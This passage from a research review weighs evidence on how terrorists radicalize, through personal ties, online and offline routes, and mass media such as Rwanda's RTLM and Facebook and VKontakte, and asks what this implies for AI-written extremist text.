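The 40-country survey by Bélanger and colleagues did not test whether having radical friends predicts radical intentions, so it doesn't count against the social account. The researchers took the 12 strongest known correlates of radical intentions from the 2021 review, which has no estimate of how deviant peers relate to those intentions. When they tested the 12 together, three held up best: justifying violence to oneself, an obsessive commitment to a cause, and perceived discrimination.

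### What a tie supplies

The steps from first interest to arrival in a war zone show what a friend or relative can do that a text cannot.

A recruit first needs someone to trust. Years of experience help him judge whether a cousin is honest, but he has no such experience with the unknown author of a leaflet that makes the same argument. He also has to judge whether practical advice is reliable. Jensen and colleagues note that information about traveling to join a group is plentiful online but uneven in quality, and that an isolated person may have nobody to tell him which advice is sound.

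The group also has to trust the recruit. A man who has read every issue of an Islamic State magazine may be a sincere believer or a police informant, but a brother or an old friend can vouch for him. This vetting protects both the group and the recruit. In a sample of American Islamic State supporters, Jensen and colleagues found that 26 percent of those without close personal ties to other extremists had contact with undercover agents, compared with 16 percent of those with such ties.

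Friends also reinforce a belief day after day. *The Homegrown Young Radicals Of Next-Gen Jihad* describes cliques that amplified their members' grievances, strengthened their bonds and made it easier for them to withdraw from the surrounding society. A viewer who loses interest in a video can close it without anyone following up.

A group can also offer status. Denis Cuspert, a Berlin rapper with a modest career, began associating with Salafists around 2008. A well-known preacher mentored him, and within about three years he was a sought-after speaker at seminars across Germany. He left the country in 2012, after the government banned Millatu Ibrahim, a group he had helped lead.

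Obligation can then make it hard to stay behind. Of Reynolds's 99 fighters, at least ten traveled with a spouse or children, and another 21 traveled with other relatives or went to join them. Of the 47 fighters whose family status Reynolds could establish, 23 were married and 17 had children, even though theories of activism predict that family responsibilities keep people away from dangerous causes.

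Finally, a traveler needs money, documents, a route and someone to meet him. Abdi Nur, who joined the Islamic State in 2014, helped and advised 11 other members of a Minneapolis network. Relatives sometimes carried supplies. German airport police twice searched the luggage of a Cologne woman whose two sons had left to fight in Syria. They found 50 assault-rifle magazines the first time and 187 the second, and let her continue to Turkey both times.

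This practical help may explain why ties are much more common among foreign fighters than among people who plan attacks at home. Jensen and colleagues compared 135 Americans who tried to join the Islamic State abroad with 89 who plotted attacks for it in the United States between 2013 and 2020. Among the travelers, 48 percent had an extremist relative, romantic partner or friend from before they radicalized, compared with 13.5 percent of the plotters. Forty-one travelers, and none of the plotters, had a tie to someone experienced in getting fighters abroad. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and family origin, people with close ties had 5.6 times the odds of being a traveler.

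Attacking at home with an easily available weapon requires less help than travelling to fight abroad. Studies of foreign fighters, the strongest evidence that recruitment happens through social ties, are therefore a poor guide to the attacks that worry Western governments most. But the plotters may have been less isolated than they seem, because the researchers did not count contacts outside the United States.

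Nearly 60 percent of the plotters also had contact with an informant or undercover agent. Christopher Cornell, who had no extremist friends or relatives, looked online for people to go to Syria with. He met an FBI informant instead, and said he did not think Islam permitted an attack in the United States. The informant allegedly invented a story about an Islamic State commander who had blessed such attacks, and Cornell then began to plan one. If that account is right, the informant's personal assurance removed an objection that Cornell's own reading had not.

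### Friends on chat apps

If a former classmate in Syria sends a young man videos and answers his questions through a messaging app, one researcher might record this as online radicalization and another as recruitment by a friend. *Rethinking Online Radicalization* (Whittaker, 2022) argues that the online and offline worlds are now too entangled to separate meaningfully.

Whether another person took part matters more for judging propaganda. In Reynolds's four confirmed cases of online recruitment, contacts on social media recruited women, each of whom met up with another woman just before traveling to Turkey. These cases show that recruiters can work at a distance, but not that a text can recruit someone by itself. The correlation of 0.31 for contact with extremists on social media also concerns relationships between people. Some of the rise in Kanol's figures for the internet may reflect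 friends and recruiters moving online. Whether a chatbot could take the place of such a person is a separate question.

If every exchange of messages counts as a tie, the social account of recruitment will fit almost any case and no evidence could count against it. A fair test would need to define a tie in advance, for example as repeated contact with an identifiable person before the recruit committed himself.

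### Friends who never join

Many people have extremist friends and never join anything. Even deep involvement in a group did not always lead to travel. After the German government banned Millatu Ibrahim, about 30 members left the country, but many others stayed, and some of them kept recruiting.

Network studies start with people who left to fight and look backward, so they miss most people who had a friend or relative in the movement but stayed home. In an invented example, a movement recruits from a community of five million people, and 1,000 of them become fighters. Of these fighters, 880 had a friend or relative in the movement, which matches the 88 percent in Sageman's sample. If 20,000 other people had such a tie but stayed home, about one in 24 people with a tie joined, compared with about one in 40,000 people without one. A tie would then be an enormous risk factor, yet 96 percent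 of the people who had one would never have joined.

Other relationships can make radicalization less likely. *Is radicalization a family issue?*, a systematic review, links having extremist relatives to more radicalization, and commitment to family to less radicalization. A young man with one radical friend may also have parents and a girlfriend who would be horrified if he became an extremist.

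### Influence or similarity

People tend to befriend others like themselves. Two angry young men may meet because they are both angry, and later join the same group without either having influenced the other. Their shared membership would then look like recruitment through friends even though friendship had no effect. Similarly, people who already hold extremist attitudes may choose to watch extremist videos, so a correlation between the two doesn't show that the videos changed anyone's attitudes.

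Jensen and colleagues partly address the possibility that extremists became friends because of a shared interest in jihad. They counted someone as a trusted friend only if the friendship began before either person radicalized. About 13 percent of their sample, all of them travelers, had such a friend. Family ties are also useful evidence because people don't choose their relatives for their politics. A third of the travelers had a family member in their extremist network, compared with a tenth of the plotters.

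The comparison between travelers and plotters also helps because everyone in the sample already supported the Islamic State, so a general leaning toward extremism cannot easily explain why the travelers had more ties. Jensen and colleagues concede that people who prefer to attack at home have less reason to seek out other jihadists. That might explain why the plotters made few new contacts, but not why they had fewer extremist relatives.

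Similarity may still explain why friends and relatives came to support the group in the first place. Brothers grow up in the same home, and old friends may have shared a grievance long before either heard of the Islamic State. Some cases do suggest influence. In Minneapolis, two brothers brought three cousins into the network, and the cousins later helped radicalize others. But a few court files cannot show what the cousins would have done on their own. A better test would study people put together by chance, such as cellmates or classmates, and record their views before they met. Until someone runs such a test, there is much stronger evidence that ties help willing people reach a war than that ties make them willing.

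## Online, offline and mixed routes into terrorism

Researchers also use case files to compare the influence of online material with that of other people. They read what police, courts, journalists or prison staff recorded about each offender, classify the influence on him as mainly online, mainly offline or mixed, and then compare how dangerous the groups were. In studies that end in 2021 or earlier, people who radicalized online carried out a smaller share of their planned attacks than people who radicalized offline, but they made up a growing proportion of cases.

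### How researchers assign a route

Some studies record only what offenders did online. In *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers*, Gill, Corner and colleagues studied 223 jihadist and far-right offenders who were convicted in the United Kingdom between 1990 and 2014 or died carrying out an attack there. The team had planned to study only people who radicalized online, but that would have left no comparison group, so they searched press reports and court papers for particular behaviors. They found online activity connected with radicalization or attack planning in 61 percent of cases. Fifty-four percent of offenders had learned about some part of their plans online, and 29 percent had communicated with other radicals online. The true figures may be higher, because the researchers counted a behavior as absent whenever their sources didn't mention it.

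Whittaker (2021) similarly studied 231 Islamic State terrorists in the United States, whose cases dated from 2010 to 2020. In their review *Terrorism and the internet*, Binder and Kenyon (2022) report that 92 percent of these terrorists had been active online and more than 80 percent had interacted there with people who shared their ideology. Neither set of figures measures how much the internet influenced anyone.

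Other researchers do assign people to routes. Reinares and colleagues studied 178 people arrested in Spain for jihadist activity between 2013 and 2016, and could classify the setting in which 119 of them had radicalized before they became involved in terrorism. Hamid and Ariza's *Offline Versus Online Radicalisation* covers 439 jihadists who took part in 245 completed or foiled attacks in eight Western countries from 2014 through 2020. It draws on official statements, court papers, press reports and 40 interviews.

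In their scheme, a person's route was mostly offline if he radicalized in contact with relatives, friends, recruiters or like-minded people in places such as mosques and prisons. It was mostly online if the contact was with like-minded people or a recruiter on apps such as Telegram. A separate category covered people who had no known contact of either kind and had apparently radicalized through propaganda alone.

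The most detailed files come from England and Wales, where prison and probation staff write a risk assessment of nearly everyone convicted of an extremist offense, usually after interviewing the offender. Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall (2021), in *Exploring the role of the Internet in radicalisation and offending*, read the reports completed between 2010 and 2017 and identified a route for 235 people. Their 2022 paper, *The Internet and radicalisation pathways*, added reports up to the end of 2021, which brought the number to 437.

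| Study | People with a route | Online | Mixed | Offline | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinares and colleagues, Spain, 2013–16 | 119 | 35% | 40% | 24% | Left out |
| Hamid and Ariza, eight countries, 2014–20 | About 364 of 439 | 18%, plus 2% without social contact | 9% | 54% | 17% |
| Kenyon and colleagues, England and Wales, reports from 2010–17 | 235 | 12% | 48% | 40% | Left out |
| Kenyon and colleagues, England and Wales, reports from 2010–21 | 437 | 25% | 47% | 29% | Left out |

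The percentages differ partly because the researchers counted differently. Reinares and colleagues excluded 59 people they could not classify. Including them in the total would lower the online share in Spain from 35 to about 24 percent, much closer to the figure for the eight countries. Different definitions probably also explain the gap between 9 and 48 percent for mixed routes. A man who first found jihadist videos online and later joined a local group would count as mixed in England, but Hamid and Ariza could have classed him as mostly offline.

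The English rule has its own weakness, because it can miss offline contacts. The researchers classed a case as online if the report described online activity or contact with extremists and didn't mention offline meetings. Some of these offenders may have had a radical friend whom they kept quiet about or the assessor left out.

People radicalized online have also usually had contact with others. In the earlier English study, 76 percent of the online group had interacted with like-minded people on the internet. Hamid and Ariza's main online category includes, by definition, only people who had such contact. The route categories record where the influence took place, but not whether it came from a person or a video, so a large online share is weak evidence that propaganda works by itself.

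### Completed attacks

Hamid and Ariza report that offline jihadists were three times as successful as online ones at completing attacks. That figure compares the ratio of completed to foiled cases in each group, which was 68 to 170 offline and 9 to 68 online. Measured as a share of each whole group, 29 percent of the 238 offline jihadists took part in a completed attack, compared with 12 percent of the 77 online ones, a ratio of about two and a half.

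The difference is larger among people who acted alone. Sixty percent of offline lone attackers completed their attacks, compared with 18 percent of online ones. Among those who acted in groups, 19 percent of offline attackers and 5 percent of online attackers did. Police foil group plots more often, and offline jihadists mostly acted in groups, so the overall comparison understates the gap in completion rates between offline and online jihadists.

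The gap in deaths is wider still. Attackers from the offline route killed 370 people, and those from the online route killed 7. This comparison is less stable because a few very large attacks, such as those in Paris in 2015 and Nice in 2016, strongly affect the total.

Kenyon and colleagues found a similar pattern among 137 offenders who had carried out an attack or been convicted of preparing one. Fifty-eight percent of the offline group completed their plots, compared with 22 percent of the mixed group and 18 percent of the online group. Police or the security services had stopped every online plot that failed. The online group included only 17 people, however, so 18 percent represents three people.

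The offline plots were also easier to complete on average. Thirteen percent of them involved vandalism or other criminal damage and 15 percent involved unarmed assault, while none of the online plots involved either. About two-thirds of the online plots involved a homemade bomb, compared with half of the offline ones. Offline cases were also more common in earlier years, so changes in policing could explain part of the difference.

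A low completion rate can reflect good police work as much as a lack of ability. Several online plotters in Hamid and Ariza's data sought help on social media and found an informant or an undercover agent. An informant may also encourage a plot that would not otherwise have existed, as allegedly happened with Christopher Cornell, and each such plot counts as another online failure. Online activity can also expose people with offline experience. French police arrested Mohamed Ouharani, who had returned from Syria, only after he searched the internet for weapons and information about an earlier attack on a Jewish museum.

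The two studies used different sources and have different flaws, yet both found that online plotters succeeded less often. The difference was probably real in those years, though its size is uncertain.

### What the capability ratings measure

Prison and probation assessors also rated how able each offender was to cause serious harm at the time of the offense. In the earlier study by Kenyon and colleagues, the assessors gave the top capability rating to 5 percent of the online group, 22 percent of the mixed group and 41 percent of the offline group. The online group had 29 members, so 5 percent can only be one person. The online group also ranked lowest in the enlarged study, which had 108 people.

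The comparison of routes is partly circular, because offline contacts help determine both a person's route and their capability rating. One of the three items that assessors consider under capability is access to networks, funding and equipment, so someone who knows no other extremists in person starts with a lower score. This is a sensible way to assess risk, since an offline associate who can supply a weapon makes an attack easier.

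The law also affects who is in the online group. In England and Wales, people can go to prison for possessing or spreading terrorist material, and 57 percent of the online group in the enlarged study had committed their offense entirely online. Only 16 percent of the online group were attackers, compared with 51 percent of the offline group. A country that did not prosecute people for such material would imprison fewer harmless online offenders, so its online group would look more dangerous even if the internet influenced people in the same way.

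Assessors also rated the mixed group highest on engagement and intent. Sixty-seven percent of its members were highly engaged with an extremist group or cause, compared with 50 percent of the offline group and 32 percent of the online group. Forty-eight percent of the mixed group were rated high on intent, meaning readiness to offend for the cause, compared with 36 percent of the offline group and 15 percent of the online group. The mixed group also had the highest rate of later convictions under terrorism law, at 10 percent, compared with 2 percent for the offline group and 3 percent for the online group. These conviction rates are rough because some offenders had been free for years while others were still in prison.

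### Eight people who radicalized alone

Hamid and Ariza describe eight people, or 2 percent of their sample, as having radicalized through propaganda alone. These cases come closest to showing the effect of a text or video on its own. All eight people completed an attack, but none killed anyone.

The completion rate of 100 percent is based on only eight people, too few for a reliable estimate. Even if they were a random sample of everyone who radicalizes this way, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 63 to 100 percent. The sample was not random, because Hamid and Ariza used this label only when the authorities had publicly described someone as having radicalized alone. Investigators have more reason to reconstruct and publicize the history of a man who attacked than of one they stopped early.

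About 75 other people in the data had an unknown route. If 20 of them were foiled plotters who had radicalized alone, that group's completion rate would fall to 29 percent, the same as for the offline group. Official accounts can also be wrong about a person's contacts, and Hamid and Ariza acknowledge that new information could change their coding.

Individual cases suggest that a video can matter. Roshonara Choudhry, who stabbed the British member of Parliament Stephen Timms in 2010, told police that a video of the jihadist preacher Abdullah Azzam had made her understand that "even women are supposed to fight." Gill and colleagues report that 14 percent of the offenders they studied decided on violence after seeing something online. But the researchers rarely knew whether it was the first extremist material the person had seen or the latest of many, so they could not tell how much difference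 it made.

### The move online and the gap since 2021

The internet's role has grown in every study that follows it over time. In the enlarged English study, the share of offenders with at least some online influence rose from 8 percent among those sentenced before 2007 to 43 percent in 2010–12 and 92 percent in 2019–21. The online route was more common than the mixed one for the first time in that last period.

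Kenyon and colleagues suggest that the pandemic may have contributed, since people spent more time online and had fewer chances to meet. But by their own figures, the pandemic can explain little of the change. Of the 64 people sentenced in 2019–21, only 22 were sentenced in or after March 2020, when the first lockdown began, and only 11 from October onward. Most of the group had radicalized, offended and been arrested before that lockdown. With so few cases, the change in ranking could also be partly due to chance.

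In *Terrorist recruitment now happens mainly online*, Binder and Baker-Beall present the same results to general readers. The "now" in the title refers to people sentenced in one legal system by the end of 2021. Kenyon (2023) acknowledges in *The Internet and Radicalisation Pathways* that the mixed route may become the most common again after the pandemic.

Newer data would matter most for minors. In the eight-country data, 38 percent of minors had radicalized mostly online, compared with 15 percent of adults. Still, most minors had radicalized offline or both online and offline, and a family member had recruited half of those who radicalized offline. Minors made up 12 percent of the sample, or about 50 people, so these percentages are rough.

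Children have since become a larger concern in Britain. *Developmental milestones and terrorism* (Kenyon and Simpson, 2024) reports that under-18s accounted for more than 13 percent of terrorism arrests there in the year to June 2021, a record at the time. *Childhood Innocence*, by the King's College London research center ICSR, counts 43 people convicted in the UK since 2016 of terrorism offenses they committed as minors. The youngest was 13, and all but one were boys. These figures do not show how the children radicalized.

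Kenyon and Simpson compared offenders by age and found that excitement, comradeship, status and susceptibility to influence mattered most among those aged 20 or under. A teenager could look for the first three in a group chat as easily as in a local gang. The paper appeared in December 2024 but uses the same risk assessments from 2010 to 2021, and only 61 of its 465 offenders were that young.

All the route figures therefore describe people who radicalized before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. They cannot show which route is most common today or how often chatbots are involved.

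### Low threat or growing threat

Binder and Kenyon estimate that 12 to 35 percent of Western terrorists in the decade to 2020 radicalized mainly online, and offer two opposing interpretations of the evidence. The first is that online radicalization poses a low threat, because the internet aids a process that usually has other causes, and people who radicalize only online tend to be isolated, have mental health problems and give away their plans. Binder and Kenyon suggest that dangerous people from the online route make up no more than 2 percent of known terrorists. The raw numbers are consistent with this. Nine of Hamid and Ariza's 439 jihadists (2 percent) radicalized online and completed an attack, and only one of the 235 offenders in the first English study was both in the online group and rated at the highest level of capability.

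That 2 percent depends on both how common the online route is and how dangerous the people who take it are. It would rise if more people took that route, even if each were no more dangerous than before.

In the second interpretation, the threat is growing. A few people who radicalize online do attack, and some give no warning. Others may look harmless because police caught them before they met anyone or made a plan. Binder and Baker-Beall describe a "thin line" between online radicalization and the more dangerous mix of online and offline, because people can go on to meet their online contacts in person. Online offenders can also influence others by spreading propaganda, and that harm would not appear in the offenders' records.

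The argument about early arrest is plausible, but it can't be tested with the files, because nobody knows what an arrested person would have done next. At the completion rates that Hamid and Ariza found, it would have taken about 580 online plotters, more than seven times the actual 77, to produce as many completed attackers as the offline route did. This calculation ignores deaths and assumes that online plotters would remain as easy to catch.

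Kenyon suggests that the overall threat of serious harm in England and Wales may be starting to fall, because the online route has become more common and the people who take it are less dangerous. That doesn't follow from the shares alone. Suppose courts convict 100 extremists in one period, 40 of them attackers. In the next period they convict 60 more people for posting propaganda, for a total of 160, and the number of attackers stays at 40. The share of attackers falls from 40 to 25 percent even though the public is no safer.

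The low-threat reading better describes the average person who radicalized online and was convicted in those years. But it is a poor basis for forecasting, because the number of such people, how police find them and the online services they use can all change.

### Are the routes really separate?

Gill and colleagues say that the division between online and offline radicalization may be a "false dichotomy," because plotters regularly use both settings for different tasks. A plotter might discuss with friends whether an attack is justified, then look up online how to build a bomb. Compared with other offenders in their sample, those who learned online had more than four times the odds of having dealt with fellow believers face to face. If the internet were replacing personal contact, the opposite should be true. The first English study also found overlap, since 42 percent of its offline group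 had used the internet for extremist purposes.

Kenyon and colleagues agreed with the objection in 2021, but in 2022 they argued that their new results contradicted it, because the online route had become the most common. The new results show that assessors knew of no offline contact with extremists for many offenders, but not that such people radicalize through a different process. Whittaker, for one, denies that they do.

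Hamid and Ariza defend the distinction between online and offline radicalization by separating what makes a person susceptible from where that person is recruited. In their example, a man with a broken family and a criminal past comes to hate his society, then meets an Islamic State member online who befriends him over several months and persuades him to go to Syria. They would call this online radicalization because he was recruited online, even though his reasons for listening came from his life offline. The rule is clear, but it means that we cannot infer what caused someone to radicalize from the route they took. Removing the website might have prevented this man's radicalization, or he might have met a recruiter somewhere else.

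The distinction between online and offline routes is still useful to police, who need different tools and legal powers to watch a chat group than to watch a gym. But Gill and Corner, in an earlier study of lone attackers that Gill and colleagues summarize, concluded that the important division was between attackers who interacted with others and those who did not. Most of the studies of these routes don't separate cases this way.

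### The missing comparison group

None of these studies includes people who never became extremists. This matters because almost everyone now uses the internet. According to figures that Kenyon and colleagues cite, the average British adult's time online doubled from 12 hours a week in 2007 to 24 in 2017, and the share of adult internet users with a social media account rose from 22 to 77 percent. Over roughly the same years, the share of convicted extremists with some online influence rose from 35 to 83 percent. That rise may simply reflect the growth in internet use across the whole population.

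American data show the same pattern. In PIRUS, a database of extremists in the United States, social media use rose from about 25 percent in 2005–10 to 75 percent in 2011–16. Researchers judged social media to be the primary influence in just 17 percent of the later cases. They counted it as primary only if a person's exposure to extremist ideas and more than half of their socialization took place online.

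Hamid and Ariza quote a much higher figure from the same research, 52 percent of 226 people who attacked or planned to, and say it is unclear why it differs so much from their own 18 percent. It is also hard to reconcile with the 17 percent, which is about 50 of the 295 cases in the later period, while 52 percent of 226 is about 118 people. The higher figure is probably based on a looser definition, perhaps one that counts any role for social media.

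A proper comparison would take people of the same age, sex and neighborhood as the offenders and look for the same online behavior in both groups. Ordinary online activity would then do little to distinguish offenders from other people. About half of the young Belgians in the survey described earlier had come across extremist content by accident, so a few extremist videos in an attacker's browsing history prove little. One of the offenders studied by Gill and colleagues had 17,779 files of ideological material on his computer. Few ordinary people would have that many, but the collection could be a sign of his commitment rather than its cause.

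Comparing attackers with people who hold extreme views but never act would show whether anything online helps turn belief into violence. Researchers would need equally detailed records for both groups, which are hard to get because police seize and search attackers' computers but usually not those of law-abiding radicals.

For now, the number of terrorists provides a rough check. If the internet were creating many new ones, the total should have risen as internet use spread. Among British offenders, the share who learned online rose to 76 percent after 2012, but the number of offenders each year did not increase substantially. Gill and Corner concluded that the internet had changed how lone attackers radicalized and learned but had not increased their number. Those data end before the peak of Islamic State activity, and better policing could have hidden an increase. But they are what one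 would expect if the internet had mostly replaced older ways of finding material and allies.

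## Mass media and violence in whole populations

The strongest evidence that media can increase violence comes from natural experiments, which have the comparison group that case files on terrorists lack. In a natural experiment, an accident exposes some places to a message but not others, as when a hill blocks a radio signal or an internet connection fails. People did not choose where to live based on the broadcasts, so self-selection cannot explain a difference in violence, though it can when people seek out extremist videos. Researchers still have to show that the exposed places did not differ in other ways that could affect violence.

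### Hate radio in Rwanda

Between April and July 1994, soldiers, militias and civilians from Rwanda's Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu extremists had set up the year before, called Tutsis cockroaches and urged their extermination. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimated how much of the violence the station caused.

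RTLM had one transmitter on a mountain in the northwest and a weaker one in the capital. Rwanda is so hilly that one village might receive the signal while a ridge cut off the next. Yanagizawa-Drott used radio engineers' software to predict reception for every 90-meter square of land, and worked out what share of each village the signal reached. To measure violence, he counted the people whom local courts later prosecuted. His basic equation, for 1,065 villages, was:

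log(prosecutions) = β × share of village with reception + controls + commune effect

The commune effect limits the comparison to villages in the same commune, a district made up of several villages. The controls include the village's altitude and distance from the transmitter, because the station may have chosen its transmitter sites to reach sympathetic areas. The remaining differences in reception depend mostly on whether hills happened to block the signal.

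He estimated β at about 0.5, which means that a village with full reception had roughly 65 percent more prosecutions than one with none. But full reception was rare, and the signal reached only a tenth of the area of the median village. An increase in reception of one standard deviation, which is a more typical difference, raised participation by 12 to 13 percent.

Reception of Radio Rwanda, the less extreme government station, had no detectable effect, so access to radio alone probably does not explain the result. Prosecutions are an imperfect measure of violence, partly because villages where more Tutsis died had fewer witnesses. But a later household survey showed a similar pattern. Mothers in villages with good RTLM reception had lost more children, mainly sons, but only in households that had lived there during the genocide.

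RTLM also affected places that it did not reach. More people took part in militia violence in a village when more people within 10 kilometers of it could hear the station. Each additional listener nearby had about a fifth of the effect of one in the village, but people nearby outnumbered villagers by about 20 to one. Yanagizawa-Drott found no such effect from listeners more than 10 kilometers away, and none on violence by civilians outside the militias. He then used his equations to estimate how many people would have taken part in the violence without the station.

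| Type of violence | People prosecuted | Attributed to RTLM | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Militia | 77,000 | 22,000, of whom 16,000 through nearby villages | 29% |
| Individual | 433,000 | About 28,000 | 6.5% |
| Total | 510,000 | About 51,000 | 9.9% |

### Persuasion, permission and coordination

RTLM's broadcasts also told listeners that the new government would not punish anyone for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus who refused to join in would count as accomplices of the enemy. The threat was credible, since militias and the army killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. People could join the killing out of greed or fear without changing their opinion of Tutsis, so these estimates do not show that RTLM made 51,000 people hate Tutsis.

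Radio can also coordinate people. Someone who would not attack alone may join an attack if he expects others to come, and a popular broadcast lets him assume that his neighbors have heard the same call. An earlier version of *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2012) modeled this as an effect separate from the content of the message. Consistent with the model, militia violence hardly changed with reception when coverage was low, then rose sharply once the signal covered much of a village, although the confidence intervals are wide.

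*Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (Danning, 2018) cites reports that RTLM also told listeners where to find particular victims and read out the license plates of people trying to escape. The 10 percent estimate includes the effect of this operational help, along with the effects of persuasion, permission and coordination.

Interviews with the killers suggest that social ties mattered more than radio. Straus (2007), in *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?*, rejects the view that RTLM was a primary cause of the genocide. Most of the 210 perpetrators he interviewed said that local people had mobilized them. Typically, local leaders and young toughs formed a violent core and then recruited other men. Straus also notes that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. But a follow-up chapter, *Rethinking Rwanda's "Radio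 Machete"* (2019), accepts that the station set off some attacks and may have spurred some key people to act.

The two accounts are compatible. If RTLM caused 10 percent of participation, the other 90 percent would have happened without it. The effect on nearby villages is also what one would expect if the radio influenced a few hard-liners and they recruited others in person.

### Reception and listening

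Danning, who worked for an American free-speech organization when he wrote his article, objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans heard the radio in bars, at work and in other people's houses. One militia member spent his mornings listening to the radio on the roof of his shop, then told people what he had heard. About 34 percent of households owned a radio, although the signal reached only about 20 percent of the population.

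If people in villages with poor reception heard the broadcasts anyway, the villages differed less in exposure than the map shows, which would normally make the station look less influential than it was. The objection is more damaging if errors in the map were related to violence. Danning suggests they could have been, because terrain may have influenced whether families lived on hillsides or in valleys, but he has no data showing that this happened.

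He also tested whether reception helps to predict violence. He fitted the model to three-quarters of the villages and used it to predict which of any two remaining villages had more prosecutions. The predictions were right 64.4 percent of the time with reception included and 64.5 percent without it. This is a good reason not to use reception to forecast where violence will occur, but it is weak evidence against a causal effect. A real cause can add almost nothing to a prediction if it varies little, and 72 percent of the variation in reception comes from differences between communes, which both versions of the model already included.

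Danning also cites a 2017 study by Nyseth Brehm that compared whole communes and found no link between RTLM coverage and the level of killing. However, that approach doesn't use the nearly random differences in reception between nearby places. Reception was better in the north, where fewer Tutsis lived, so a comparison of regions could hide a real effect.

The spillover between villages is harder to interpret. Yanagizawa-Drott considered whether nearby reception only appeared to matter because a village's own reception was measured with error. He calculated that such errors would produce a coefficient of about 0.16, far below the 2.04 he found. Danning suggests that some of the spillover may reflect listeners who traveled, rather than neighbors they recruited. The courts tried crimes where they took place, so a militia member who heard RTLM at home and killed people in the next village would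 count toward the next village's total.

### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

*Fanning the Flames of Hate* (Müller and Schwarz, 2019) examines whether social media contributed to attacks on refugees in Germany. There were 3,335 such attacks in two years, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Did Facebook fuel Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany?* (2018). Müller and Schwarz compared municipalities that were similar except in how much people used social media, and they used internet outages to help separate the effect of social media from other causes. When anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook rose nationally, attacks increased more in the municipalities with heavier use.

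That pattern could have another cause. A widely reported crime by a refugee, for instance, might produce both angry posts and attacks, and towns with many Facebook users might react more quickly. But during major outages of Facebook or the internet, the link between social media and attacks disappeared. It was also weaker when other news distracted people, and posts on subjects other than refugees had no such effect.

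The outages show that the connection mattered, but they do not isolate the effect of the content, because people who lose Facebook lose both the angry posts and a way to arrange an attack with friends. The effect was larger where users interacted more with one another, so ties between users may have strengthened the effect of the posts. In the journal version, Müller and Schwarz (2021) emphasize "echo chambers" and report that right-wing posts were narrower and more loaded than news reports.

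Another team of economists, whose own study is about Russia, argues that posts may have changed only the timing of attacks. If a man has already decided to set fire to a refugee hostel this month, angry posts might make him do it on Tuesday instead of Friday. Attacks would then follow the posts even though the monthly total stayed the same. The evidence from outages cannot rule this out, because he might also wait until his connection returned.

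The Russia team also cites research that makes it less likely that posts affect only the timing of attacks. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found that hate crimes fell after a German law required large platforms to remove hateful posts. A lasting fall is hard to explain if posts change only when people attack.

### A student network in Russia

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2019), in *Social Media and Xenophobia*, looked at totals over nine years, which avoids the problem of timing. Pavel Durov founded VKontakte (VK), the Russian equivalent of Facebook, in 2006 as a student in St. Petersburg. At first, people could join only by invitation through a student forum. Durov's fellow students then brought in friends and relatives at home, which gave VK an early lead in the cities they happened to come from, and that lead lasted for years.

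The researchers used the number of Durov's contemporaries from each of 625 cities to predict how widely people there used VK in 2011. They controlled for the number of older and younger students from the same city, because some cities may always have sent more people to that university. Then they tested whether predicted VK use was related to hate crimes between 2007 and 2015.

On average, the researchers found no consistent effect of VK use on hate crime, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large one. The effect depended on how nationalist a city had been beforehand, measured by its vote for the xenophobic party Rodina in 2003. Having 10 percent more VK users meant about 22 percent more hate crime where Rodina had done best, and close to no change where it had done worst. The pattern was especially strong for crimes by more than one attacker, which suggests that VK helped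 people find accomplices. As the team explains in FREE Policy Briefs, a social network makes it easier to find like-minded people for something illegal and shameful, and less risky to ask them.

VK may also have changed people's views. In 2018 the researchers surveyed 4,447 people in 124 cities, asking how many statements on a list they agreed with but not which ones. Half the lists included an extra statement about disliking some ethnic groups. The difference between the two average counts implied that 38 percent agreed with it, while 33 percent admitted this when asked directly. In cities with 10 percent more VK users, the share implied by the lists was 9.5 percentage points higher.

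This estimate is too large to take literally, because by the same equation, doubling the number of users would add about 66 percentage points to the average of 38 percent, for an impossible total of 104 percent. The estimate is also imprecise, since the researchers report only that the 90 percent confidence interval excludes zero, a looser standard than the usual 95 percent.

Another possible problem is that hate crimes may be more likely to be recorded where more people discuss them online. Bursztyn and colleagues reply that this should matter most in small cities with little local news. But when they left small cities out, the effect grew, though it lost statistical significance. If online discussion improved recording, the effect should also have grown as VK spread, but if anything it shrank.

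Unlike RTLM, VK does not seem to have worked by making people feel that hostility was permitted. In cities with more VK users, hostility was more common, but the gap between what people believed and what they would admit was also wider, so hostility had become more shameful to express. Violence still rose in nationalist cities.

Other studies that Danning reviews also found that the effect of media depends on existing hostility. Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews in parts of Germany with a history of antisemitism and reduced them where there was little. In the United States, broadband access raised racial hate crime only in areas with more racism. In such cases, content and social ties both contribute to the violence, because a message has more effect where hostile people can act on it together.

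### From mass violence to terrorism

Terrorism is much rarer than the violence in these studies. Rwandan courts prosecuted about 510,000 people in a population of some seven million. Germany had nearly 1,700 attacks on refugees a year, whereas the eight Western countries in Hamid and Ariza's data together had about 35 completed or foiled jihadist attacks a year. An effect on people willing to join a crowd or threaten a neighbor may not extend to the far smaller number willing to plan a terrorist attack.

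A small average effect matters most when violence is already common. If deaths in Rwanda were proportional to prosecutions, an assumption Yanagizawa-Drott calls speculative, RTLM caused about 50,000 deaths. The commander of the UN peacekeepers had asked other countries to jam the station, but American officials, who estimated the cost at about $4 million, decided against it. By comparison, 10 percent of 35 jihadist attacks a year would be three or four attacks. That would be serious, but the yearly number varies by more than that by chance, so a study like these would probably not detect the effect.

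An average over millions of people also may not show where the effect occurs. If AI-written text worked as VK did in Russia, most of the added violence would come from places where hostile people could already find one another, so total audience size would not predict the harm well.

There are reasons to expect AI-written text to have less effect than RTLM did. The Rwandan study compares places that had a new channel with places that did not, and for most Rwandans radio was the only source of news. On the morning after the president's assassination, Radio Rwanda played classical music while RTLM reported on the situation. The station's effect was about half as large where primary schooling was one standard deviation higher, possibly because people who could read could turn to newspapers instead. A great deal of extremist content already exists, so a new AI-written leaflet is much more likely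 than RTLM was to replace similar material that people would otherwise have read.

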